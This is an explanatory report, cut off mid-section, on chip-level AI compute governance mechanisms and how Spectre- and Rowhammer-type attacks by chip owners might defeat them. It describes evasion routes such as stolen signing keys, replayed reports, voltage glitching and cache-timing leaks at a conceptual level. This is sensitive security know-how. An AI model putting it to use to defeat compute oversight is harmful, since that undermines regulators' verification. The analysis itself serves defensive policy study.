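# Can chip-level governance of AI compute withstand Spectre- and Rowhammer-type attacks?

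## What is hardware-enabled compute governance, and what is a software-initiated attack?

Compute governance is the effort to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power, or compute, it needs. Governments already attempt this with export controls on advanced chips and with legal duties that apply above a set amount of training computation. Hardware-enabled compute governance would do part of this through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its enclosure that verify or limit how the chip is used. Such a mechanism might help establish where the chip is, count the operations it performs, or stop it when a licence runs out. The chips are AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs).

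People who want to escape such limits have a reason to attack the mechanism. One way to do so is a software-initiated attack, in which the attacker runs code on the machine without opening or probing the hardware. Two families of these attacks, Spectre and Rowhammer, have let ordinary programs read or alter data that the hardware should have kept out of their reach.

### Why compute, and why the chip

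*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large training clusters are detectable because they use so much power. 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs draw more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide, though an operator might put them underground or inside another industrial site. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, the supply chain is narrow, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

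The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them.

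Export controls run into a similar problem once a chip has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that neither exporters nor US officials could reliably tell who held a chip after its sale. In one case it describes, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, put them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom she interviewed, stressed how uncertain such totals are, because researchers must infer them from the schemes investigators happened to catch.

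A chip-level mechanism would provide evidence that does not depend on the chip holder's word. Some designs would also let an authority act remotely. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) divides these functions into verification, in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, and operating licences, without which the chip will not run.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Legislators may fold it into the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, so exporters could conceivably comply without adding any new function to the silicon.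 Under the most demanding option, the chip answers timed signals that let a regulator bound its location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, who recalled NVIDIA representatives telling him that the company could implement the bill's measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, had called the same mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a set of bills tightening chip sales to China.

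Foster and the industry group disagree about whether a company can build the function. Even if one can, the chip's owner might be able to defeat it, and judging whether they could requires some knowledge of how the machine works.

### Inside an AI server

An AI server is a computer with one or more accelerators attached. Its central processor, the host CPU, runs the operating system and, in a cloud, a hypervisor, software that divides one machine among several customers. Programs on the host send commands to the accelerator through a driver, a component of the operating system with high privileges.

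*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour in NVIDIA's GPUs. The driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands to the GPU and sets up the boundaries between programs. User code runs on the GPU's cores with the lowest privilege. A memory management unit on the GPU translates the addresses each program uses and enforces those boundaries. The GPU System Processor, a small management processor, runs trusted firmware, the low-level software that starts and configures the device.

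The accelerator also has its own DRAM, the standard technology for a computer's working memory. Graphics and workstation cards use GDDR, while most data-centre AI chips use HBM, a type of DRAM that manufacturers stack in layers close to the processor. This memory holds model weights and users' data. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it also holds the page tables, which determine which physical memory each program can access. Data that enforces security is therefore stored in the same memory as data that any program can write.

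Everything else depends on the root of trust, the small hardware component that holds the chip's identity key and checks the first firmware it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, gives the start-up order that an NVIDIA engineer posted on the company's forum. Start-up begins with an external root of trust, if the board has one, then moves to a first processor on the GPU, then to the GPU System Processor, and then to an engine called SEC2. Outsiders still cannot see some of the internal hand-off. New firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, so the machine's owner delivers it to the chip. A chip working as designed will run the firmware only if it has a valid signature, a check known as secure boot.

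Recent accelerators add a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines a system in which the CPU encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine so that the host can neither read nor alter it. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends the protected area to the CPU–GPU link, the GPU's memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The NVLink protection is new. In April 2026 Ansari, relying on earlier literature, still described GPU confidential computing as limited to one GPU at a time, which would have ruled out any serious use on large training runs.

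### Remote attestation, step by step

Most verification proposals rely on remote attestation, in which a chip uses a signed statement to prove its identity and its firmware or software to a distant party. For the H100, the process starts during manufacture, when NVIDIA fuses keys into each chip, according to Ansari, who cites a report from the research organisation RAND. A certificate ties an identity key to the company. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switches that link its GPUs, specifies that only the attesting component can access the private key and that its certificate chain leads back to an NVIDIA authority.

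When the machine starts, the hardware takes measurements, which are in effect cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and software it loads. To check the chip's state later, a verifier, who might be a customer or a regulator, generates a nonce, a random number used once. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the next steps. The request goes to the driver, which asks the GPU System Processor for signed measurements, and the verifier receives the report with the GPU's certificate. The verifier checks that the certificate is genuine and still valid, and that the signature on the report matches it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also includes checks that the nonce in the report matches the one sent and that the measurements equal the reference values for approved firmware and drivers.

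The report travels through a driver that the owner controls. The driver can delay or drop the report, but any change would invalidate its signature. This protection fails if someone copies the signing key, because they could then sign a false report about the chip's state or the country it is in, and the signature would still be valid.

A second limit concerns changes made after launch. In the Blackwell paper's description, the measurement covers software as loaded at launch, so it will still match if something later alters that software in memory.

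### Four ways to fail

A mechanism can fail because of a programmer's mistake (a bug) in the driver, the firmware or the verifier's code. Bugs are common, and the maker can usually fix them with an update. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS sketches a design with a security module that would block the chip until its owner installed the current firmware.

In a software-initiated attack on hardware behaviour, the attacker's program makes the hardware do something that the targeted software's developers assumed it would not, so the attack can work even if their code contains no mistakes. Spectre exploits transient execution, work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards, which can leave measurable traces of secret data. Rowhammer exploits a flaw in DRAM that lets repeated access to one row of memory change bits in nearby rows. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible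 AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) attribute Spectre to leaks between layers of abstraction and conclude that designers must examine the layers together as well as individually. An update may block a known attack route, but it does not change the silicon.

Physical attacks need access to the device and usually some equipment. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, and report that both are getting cheaper. The TEEs now on sale offer little protection against such attacks. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), their designs assume that nobody with physical access will attack them and that the manufacturer is honest.

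That second assumption covers flaws built in during manufacture. Someone might hide a malicious circuit, or Trojan, in the design. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that someone in the supply chain might simply keep a copy of the hardware key.

Side-channel attacks can be physical or software-initiated. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, from which an attacker can infer protected data. Picking up the signal with a probe beside the chip is a physical attack, while timing operations from within a program is a software-initiated one. The distinction matters because the defences differ. Seals and sensor meshes can detect an opened enclosure, but a software-initiated attack doesn't require opening it.

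### The owner as adversary

Security engineers built these protections for cloud customers. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which a customer shares a cloud with other tenants and worries about them and perhaps about the hypervisor. In compute governance, however, the customer may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues observe that monitoring AI chips implies a threat model in which users could be attackers, and CNAS counts anyone who tries to get around a mechanism as an adversary, including a company evading regulation.

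Owners start from a strong position. They have administrator rights and can replace the operating system or modify the driver. They also choose the machine's settings and can take as long as they like.

This changes how to read the research on attacks, much of which measures success by privilege escalation, meaning that a program gains rights over a system that nobody gave it. For example, Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, to get from an ordinary user program into other programs' GPU memory, and from there to full administrator control of the host. That is among the worst outcomes for a cloud provider, but an owner who wants to cheat a regulator has administrator control from the day the machine arrives. Lin and colleagues also extracted cryptographic keys, but these came from another program's use of a software library, and the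 GPU's own identity key is a different target. Their result matters for governance to the extent that the same kind of fault could reach something that an administrator cannot.

An attack that works only for someone who already has administrator rights matters more to a regulator than to a cloud tenant. A tenant who trusts the provider can often disregard it, but a regulator cannot, because every owner has those rights. The regulator also has little interest in whether a TEE keeps an owner's data secret from the owner's own operating system, but needs the report about that data to be true.

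Software attacks deserve separate attention, even though an owner can open the chip, because they can be easier to repeat across many chips and harder to detect. An owner must open chips one at a time, but a program that works on one may work on thousands of the same design. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not need to be impossible to tamper with, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered, as in nuclear safeguards. A software attack that leaves every seal intact threatens even this more modest standard.

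### What has to stay protected

A published attack therefore matters here if it lets the owner reach a protected asset, meaning a key, counter, licence, rule or piece of firmware that must stay secret or correct for a mechanism to work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes security in the usual terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hardware-enabled mechanisms also need freshness.

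Secrecy matters most for private keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who can read a chip's key could defeat a location check by loading the key onto a second chip in an approved country and having that chip answer the regulator's signals. Spectre-type attacks read data, so they would do the most damage by exposing private keys.

Counters, rules and firmware need to be correct, though most of them are not secret. The public key a chip uses to recognise genuine licences can be published, but if owners can replace it with their own, they can issue themselves licences. Usage counters can also be public, but owners must not be able to alter them. The H100 already has some that track operations and data transfers, but Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because they are exposed through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. Rowhammer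 threatens correctness more directly than Spectre because it alters data, but leaked secrets can also undermine correctness, since a stolen signing key makes false reports possible.

A report or licence is fresh if it describes the present. Without the nonce, an owner could record a good report once and replay it for years. Licences need a similar guard. O'Gara and colleagues describe one in which each new licence has a higher serial number and the chip rejects any number lower than the last. This works as long as nobody can lower the last number stored on the chip.

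Availability is the property that an owner can most easily take away, for example by unplugging a cable, but it can also fail with no one at fault. Intel warns in the documentation for its attestation service that no attestation token comes back when NVIDIA's verification service is slow or down, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. The consequences depend on the design. If a chip stops working without a fresh licence, the owner has to solve the problem, but if it only sends reports, the regulator has to decide what a missing report means. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator treat a chip as being in a restricted country if the measurements cannot rule that out.

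## Which chip-level mechanisms have been proposed, and what does each rely on?

Proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms range from software that could run on today's machines to circuits that nobody has built. They differ in what a regulator could learn or do with them, and in where they store the keys, counters and rules that have to stay secret or correct. The storage location largely determines which attacks matter.

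### Proving what a chip ran

Attestation on current GPUs covers the firmware and the software present at launch. A regulator would often want to know more, such as whether a developer trained a particular model on particular data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are trying to extend attestation that far. The managing software runs in a TEE on the host CPU. Hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start and certify a session key, which then signs any code or data the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check the signatures and confirm that the machine ran what the developer says it ran.

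Another version relies on snapshots of the accelerator's memory, which the system takes at random moments. It stores a hash of each snapshot in secure hardware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. At the audit, the developer hands over snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one snapshot to the next. This is fairly simple to build, but the auditor sees a lot of confidential material, and checking it could take skilled engineers a long time.

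Both methods cover only the jobs that a developer submits to them. An owner can run other jobs with ordinary software and no log, so workload attestation can support a claim about how someone used a chip but cannot prevent other uses. Like today's TEEs, it is also vulnerable to physical attack, and Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious TEE vulnerabilities that require no physical intrusion. They think workload attestation may still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

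### Bounding where a chip is

Location checks need much less from the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method that has attracted the most interest, which uses "landmark" servers at known positions. If an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, a landmark server nearby sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay.

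No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server, so a reply within 4 milliseconds puts it within 600 kilometres. The true distance is usually well below this bound, because networks are slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to compute its signature. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without moving the key that signs the reply. GPS would work poorly here because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

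The costs look modest. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and take perhaps six months. IAPS also expects that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing servers as landmarks would cost even less, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud servers.

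### Metering and offline licences

The cheapest way to count training compute would be to reuse the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. According to Ansari's summary, a 2024 RAND report suggests adapting these counters and adding logic that caps each one according to a licence. Ansari also cites other researchers who want chips to halt automatically after a set number of operations. The regulator would get a total for each chip, but could infer little from one chip's total about a training run that used 20,000 of them.

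Licences can also expire. In the design from CNAS, the security module that enforces firmware updates would also block any chip without a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically for each chip. The licensing is "offline" because the licence is a short signed message that can reach the chip by any route, so the scheme also works in data centres without an internet connection.

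Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to each licence, so an owner has to install new rules to keep using the chip. To detect when a licence has run out, the chip needs a secure clock or a count of its own processing cycles. An owner could get around a cycle count by leaving chips idle and saving their allowance for later. A three-month licence lets owners ignore a new rule for three months, while very short licences burden everyone who complies.

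Firmware could be the fastest way to add licensing to existing chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) concedes that the firmware design he proposed a year earlier could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure. In one such attack, the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage exactly when secure boot checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the replacement firmware may pass the check.

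### FlexHEG: a second processor that watches the first

Each of these mechanisms relies to some extent on trust in the accelerator, the host CPU or both. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move most of that trust to a small separate chip, the guarantee processor. It would monitor the accelerator, check its activity against a set of rules, and sign a certificate if the workload complies. The developer could show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model. A secure enclosure around the hardware would either show signs of tampering or respond to it, for example by destroying the accelerator with a discharge from capacitors.

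In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The interlock can record or block this traffic, and the accelerator can remain a black box. Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the interlock, including the accelerator die and the HBM stack. For a third party, they prefer the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already replace this card with one from another manufacturer, as Amazon does.

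A network card handles only the data that crosses the network, but much of a training job never leaves the server. To check the rest, the guarantee processor would read the accelerator's HBM through direct memory access, a standard way for one device to read another's memory. The developer's software would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as it happened. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of these operations and compare its results with the values in memory. For this recomputation, Petrie and Aarne suggest enough computing power to match one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

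These checks depend on accurate memory reads. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the reads, because they pass through several components. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocked third-party devices from making such reads. The rules and signing keys would sit in a separate processor, but some of the evidence would still come from the same memory that the owner's programs use.

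The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties can change the rules after deployment. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. A treaty could require three of five governments to agree. An update can also change who may sign the next one, so the list of authorised signers needs as much protection as the rules.

### Limits on links, and a count for the whole cluster

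Training a frontier model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data quickly, so a regulator could limit training by limiting which chips can talk to each other. RAND has proposed a version called Fixed Set, which would confine a training run to a certain group of GPUs. Petrie and Aarne work out how guarantee processors could do this with encryption:

1. The operator declares which chips need to exchange data.
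2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its chip's intended partners, either from an outside authority that approves the connection or from a table stored locally.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts that key so that only approved partners can read it, and sends it to them.
4. The partners load the session key and use it to decrypt the data that follows.

A chip outside the approved group could not read the data it received. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. To reduce the work involved, each sender uses one session key for all its partners. Anyone who compromises a single guarantee processor could therefore read or forge the traffic of every sender whose key it holds.

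The same links could carry a running count of computation. In the flexHEG scheme, each interlock keeps a separate figure for every chip that could have contributed to its data and attaches the whole list to whatever it sends. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list would then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If each chip passed on only a total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 from B, counting its operations twice and reaching 5,000. For a million sources, the list takes up about 30 megabytes.

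A developer might try to hide earlier training by taking a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as "external data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the system could delay it. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations on each run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

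The scheme's bookkeeping assumes a correct count on each chip. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, power measurements and inspection of the accelerator's code as possible sources of that count. If a designer chose performance counters, this scheme, the most elaborate metering proposal, would rely on the component that Ansari considers weakest against a determined owner.

### Thousands of small off-switches

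Petrie's embedded off-switch would spread the licence check across the accelerator. Designers would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing a data packet, and perform it only while it had permission.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the function stops. An owner can't reuse an old licence unless a new nonce matches an earlier one, and Petrie puts the chance of that at about 1 in 10²⁵.

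The signature check requires a public key that the manufacturer would build into the circuit, where nobody can rewrite it. The issuer keeps the matching private key. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

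Petrie also sketches variants, so that one unexpected weakness would not unlock the whole chip. One replaces public-key signatures with a secret key in each block, in case quantum computers break the signatures. Another uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each licence must include 50 of them that the block picks at random. After five years of monthly licences and some resets, an attacker might have seen half of the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second. Unlike the main design, both variants keep secrets on the chip.

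### Where the protected assets sit

| Mechanism | Must stay secret | Must stay correct | Where the design puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation | Identity keys, session key | Logging software and its record | Keys in CPU and GPU hardware; the rest in host software inside a TEE |
| Location check | Identity key | Firmware that replies; the landmark's clock and position | Accelerator hardware and firmware; outside servers |
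| Metering with existing counters | Key that signs the report | Counts and their maximum values | Accelerator circuits and firmware |
| Offline licensing | Nothing on the chip, if it uses public-key signatures | Key that recognises licences, clock or cycle count, minimum version | Security module or accelerator firmware |
| Encrypted links | Private keys, session keys | List of approved partners | Guarantee processors and their encryption circuits |
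| flexHEG | Signing key | Rules, list of authorised signers, operation counts, sampled data | Separate processor; sampled data in accelerator memory |
| Embedded off-switch | Nothing in the main design | Public key, usage allowance, random-number generator | Fixed circuits across the accelerator |

The proposals give more attention to leaked secrets than to altered data. The flexHEG requirements include resistance to "non-invasive" attacks, because such an attack could scale to many chips. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's cryptography to reveal nothing through timing or power use. For one cheaper scheme that authenticates only some of the traffic, they also suggest keeping the encryption circuits busy at all times, since an attacker could otherwise work out which messages the system was checking.

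The threat model covers firmware bugs, loopholes in the rules, physical tampering, backdoors, secret changes to the cluster and theft of authorisation keys. It does not mention Rowhammer or any other way for software to cause memory errors. The faults it discusses, such as voltage glitches, are caused with equipment. A company evading domestic rules might look for or buy a firmware flaw that would let it deny any intent if caught. A state openly breaking a treaty could put thousands of experts to work on a method that unlocks its whole fleet.

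Petrie's off-switch paper treats side channels as a way to extract secrets, and its main defense is to store no secrets on the chip. For the variants that do store secrets, he recommends giving each security block a different one and using circuits whose timing and power use reveal little. He also considers errors caused by voltage changes or lasers, and argues that an attacker would have to induce them in thousands of separate circuits. The paper does not discuss memory errors caused by software. It covers one attack that needs only software, in which the owner rewrites a workload to use parts of the chip that no security block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the layout before manufacture.

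The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants public funding for flexHEG research, asks for resilience against "sophisticated side-channel attacks" but does not mention induced memory errors. CNAS's summary of its own proposal mentions neither threat.

Timing may partly explain the omission, since flexHEG and the off-switch both date from 2025, before Lin and colleagues published their attack through GPU memory. But Rowhammer had been public for about a decade by then, and flexHEG would take some of its evidence from DRAM.

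### What exists in December 2026

Attestation is the only one of these mechanisms that chipmakers already sell in roughly the form the proposals need. NVIDIA's version still attests only to firmware and launch software, and companies such as EQTY Lab are still working on a way to record a full training run.

Chip owners can also use location-checking software. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America, the company confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. Neither case shows how well the software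 would work on a smuggler, because an owner who wants to find its chips has no reason to deceive it. The public evidence for checks by an outside party is the H100 demonstration, which *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) was still citing in May.

The more ambitious designs are mostly unbuilt. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering, including flexHEG and the off-switch, as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power use from outside and has no interlock. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop its architecture. Petrie and Aarne expect chips with built-in flexHEG hardware to displace those without it 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitting might take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. IFP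 proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype for industry to take over.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eight members of the House introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and by November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Senator Scott approved three chip-export bills on 3 December, that his was the last approval needed, and that the text could appear within days. The main bill of the three would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the other two, but this can't be confirmed until the text is published.

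If the bill passes in the form that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department will have a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, twice as long as in the original version. It will also have a year to write a rule on reporting chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that they are where they should be, including any evidence that someone has tampered with or "spoofed" the mechanism. The department will have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them if it chooses, so they might not be mandatory until the end of 2030, if at all.

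None of this would stop a chip from running. According to Reuters, Representative Foster originally planned both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act took up the tracking. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

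## How do Spectre-type attacks read data across a protection boundary?

Five of the seven mechanisms in the last section's table depend on private keys that the chip's owner must not be able to read. Processors normally keep data private by checking each memory access against the rights of the program making it. In 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program learn data it had no right to read. Both work because the methods processors use to save time leave traces that a program can detect by timing its own work.

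### Caches and timing

Fetching a value from DRAM can take a processor several hundred clock cycles, long enough to carry out hundreds of instructions. The processor therefore keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to its cores. On Intel's processors, each core usually has two levels of cache to itself and shares a third with the other cores (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018, *Spectre Attacks*). When a program reads a value that isn't in any of these caches, the processor fetches it from DRAM and keeps a copy so that the next read can be faster.

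A program can infer some of what is in the cache by timing its own reads. Suppose two programs share some memory, such as a common software library. If one of them finds that a read from the library is unexpectedly fast, the other has probably used that part of it recently. This technique, called a cache-timing attack, needs no transient execution and can work even when the program under attack is running as intended.

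Cache timing alone shows which memory locations a program used, but not the values it found there. That can still expose a cryptographic key if the program looks up different table entries depending on the key. Programmers can prevent this by writing code that accesses memory in the same way for every key. Kocher and colleagues warn that Spectre undermines even this precaution, because a processor may briefly run the code in a way the programmer did not specify.

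### Why discarded work leaves a trace

A program that holds a list of 100 items should check that a requested item number is no higher than 100 before it reads the item for a user. If the processor has to fetch that limit from DRAM, waiting for it would take hundreds of cycles. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the result of the check, usually from earlier results of the same check. It saves a checkpoint of its state and continues as if the prediction were correct. This is called speculative execution.

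When the limit arrives, the processor compares it with the requested number. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time. If it was wrong, the processor goes back to the checkpoint and follows the correct path. The program gets the same answer either way, so designers had assumed that a wrong prediction could only slow the program down.

Going back to the checkpoint erases the effects that a programmer can see, but changes to the cache can persist, according to *SoK* (2021), a study of software defences against Spectre. Data that the processor fetched during the discarded work may still be in the cache.

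The attacker still has to extract information from this leftover state. Suppose the secret is a single letter, and the discarded instructions load one of 26 pieces of data depending on which letter it is. The processor throws away the letter, but the corresponding piece of data stays in the cache. A program that times its access to all 26 pieces will find that one loads faster than the rest, which reveals the letter. The attacker then repeats this for the next letter. Spectre and Meltdown therefore also use cache timing, but the transient instructions make the cache depend on a value that the program would not otherwise have exposed.

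### Spectre and Meltdown

In a Spectre attack, the attacker tricks a program into exposing its own data. In the list example, an attacker who has trained the processor to predict valid requests could ask for an item far beyond the end of the list. The processor would run ahead and read whatever the program has stored at that position, perhaps a password. The check would then reject the request, but the trace would already be in the cache. The program's code has no error, and the program was allowed to read its own password.

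Spectre v2, a second form of the attack, exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination a program works out as it runs. The processor predicts the destination using hardware that programs on the same core share. An attacker's program can influence a prediction so that the victim program briefly runs a fragment of its own code at the wrong moment. Most of the recent findings concern this form.

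Kocher and colleagues tested the idea on their own program containing secret data and read the program's entire memory. They also wrote JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser running it. They confirmed the vulnerability on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips with Arm designs, so it was not limited to one company's processors.

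Meltdown reads protected memory directly, without having to mislead a victim. When the attack appeared, operating systems generally mapped the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, into every program's address space. This saved time, and the processor was supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading that part. On vulnerable Intel processors, a forbidden read caused an error, but only after the processor had used the value in later instructions, which left a trace in the cache. *Meltdown* (2018) reports that any user program could use this method to read all of the kernel's memory. On Linux and OS X, that included the computer's entire physical memory, and on Windows, a large fraction of it.

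The main software fix for Meltdown was to remove the kernel's memory from each program's address space. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that this technique was invented before the attack, to stop a different leak from the kernel. This fix does not protect against Spectre, because a program under attack needs access to its own data.

### Why the fixes have been partial

Turning prediction off would slow processors far too much. Kocher and colleagues argued in 2018 that a sound solution would need new processor designs and a common understanding of what a processor may leak. So far, vendors have mostly blocked particular attack routes. They have changed compilers (which translate source code into processor instructions), redesigned the predictors in new chips, and updated microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can replace).

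To block the list-checking form of Spectre, a programmer or compiler can add an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check to finish, or add code that replaces an invalid number with a harmless one. Either fix protects only the checks it is added to, and a large program contains a great many.

*TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, describes the longer history of Spectre v2. Compilers first replaced indirect branches with retpoline, which uses return instructions (normally used to end a subroutine) and gives the processor a safe prediction for them. AMD recommended its own variant, which proved insufficient, and then adopted retpoline too. The Retbleed attack showed that predictions for returns could also be influenced, and AMD responded by sending all of the kernel's returns through one protected location. Another attack, Inception, got around that, so AMD introduced saferet, which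 cleans up the prediction immediately before each return. In August 2026, *TONTOU* presented a way around saferet.

Intel relied more on redesigned hardware, and its newer processors separate the kernel's predictions from those of ordinary programs. Researchers then found that a program could still influence the kernel's predictions through the processor's record of recent branches. Intel added ways to clear or isolate that record. A later attack created the conflicting predictions within the kernel itself, so the separation did not stop it.

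*SpecIBT* (2026), which proposes a defence with a mathematical proof, attributes many of these failures to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and optimistic assumptions about attackers. Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel, despite years of work by its developers. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, describe existing fixes for Spectre v2 as often ad hoc and too specific to one attack and processor design to work on others.

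### Branch Privilege Injection, VMScape and TONTOU

Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 indicate how well current defences work. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that recent Intel processors update their predictors with a delay when they switch between programs and the kernel. An ordinary program can exploit this delay to insert a prediction that the processor labels as the kernel's. The attack read kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors, reaching 5.6 KiB (about 5,700 bytes) per second on one of them. heise online's *Intel* lists Xeon server processors among the affected products and reports that AMD and Arm processors are not affected.

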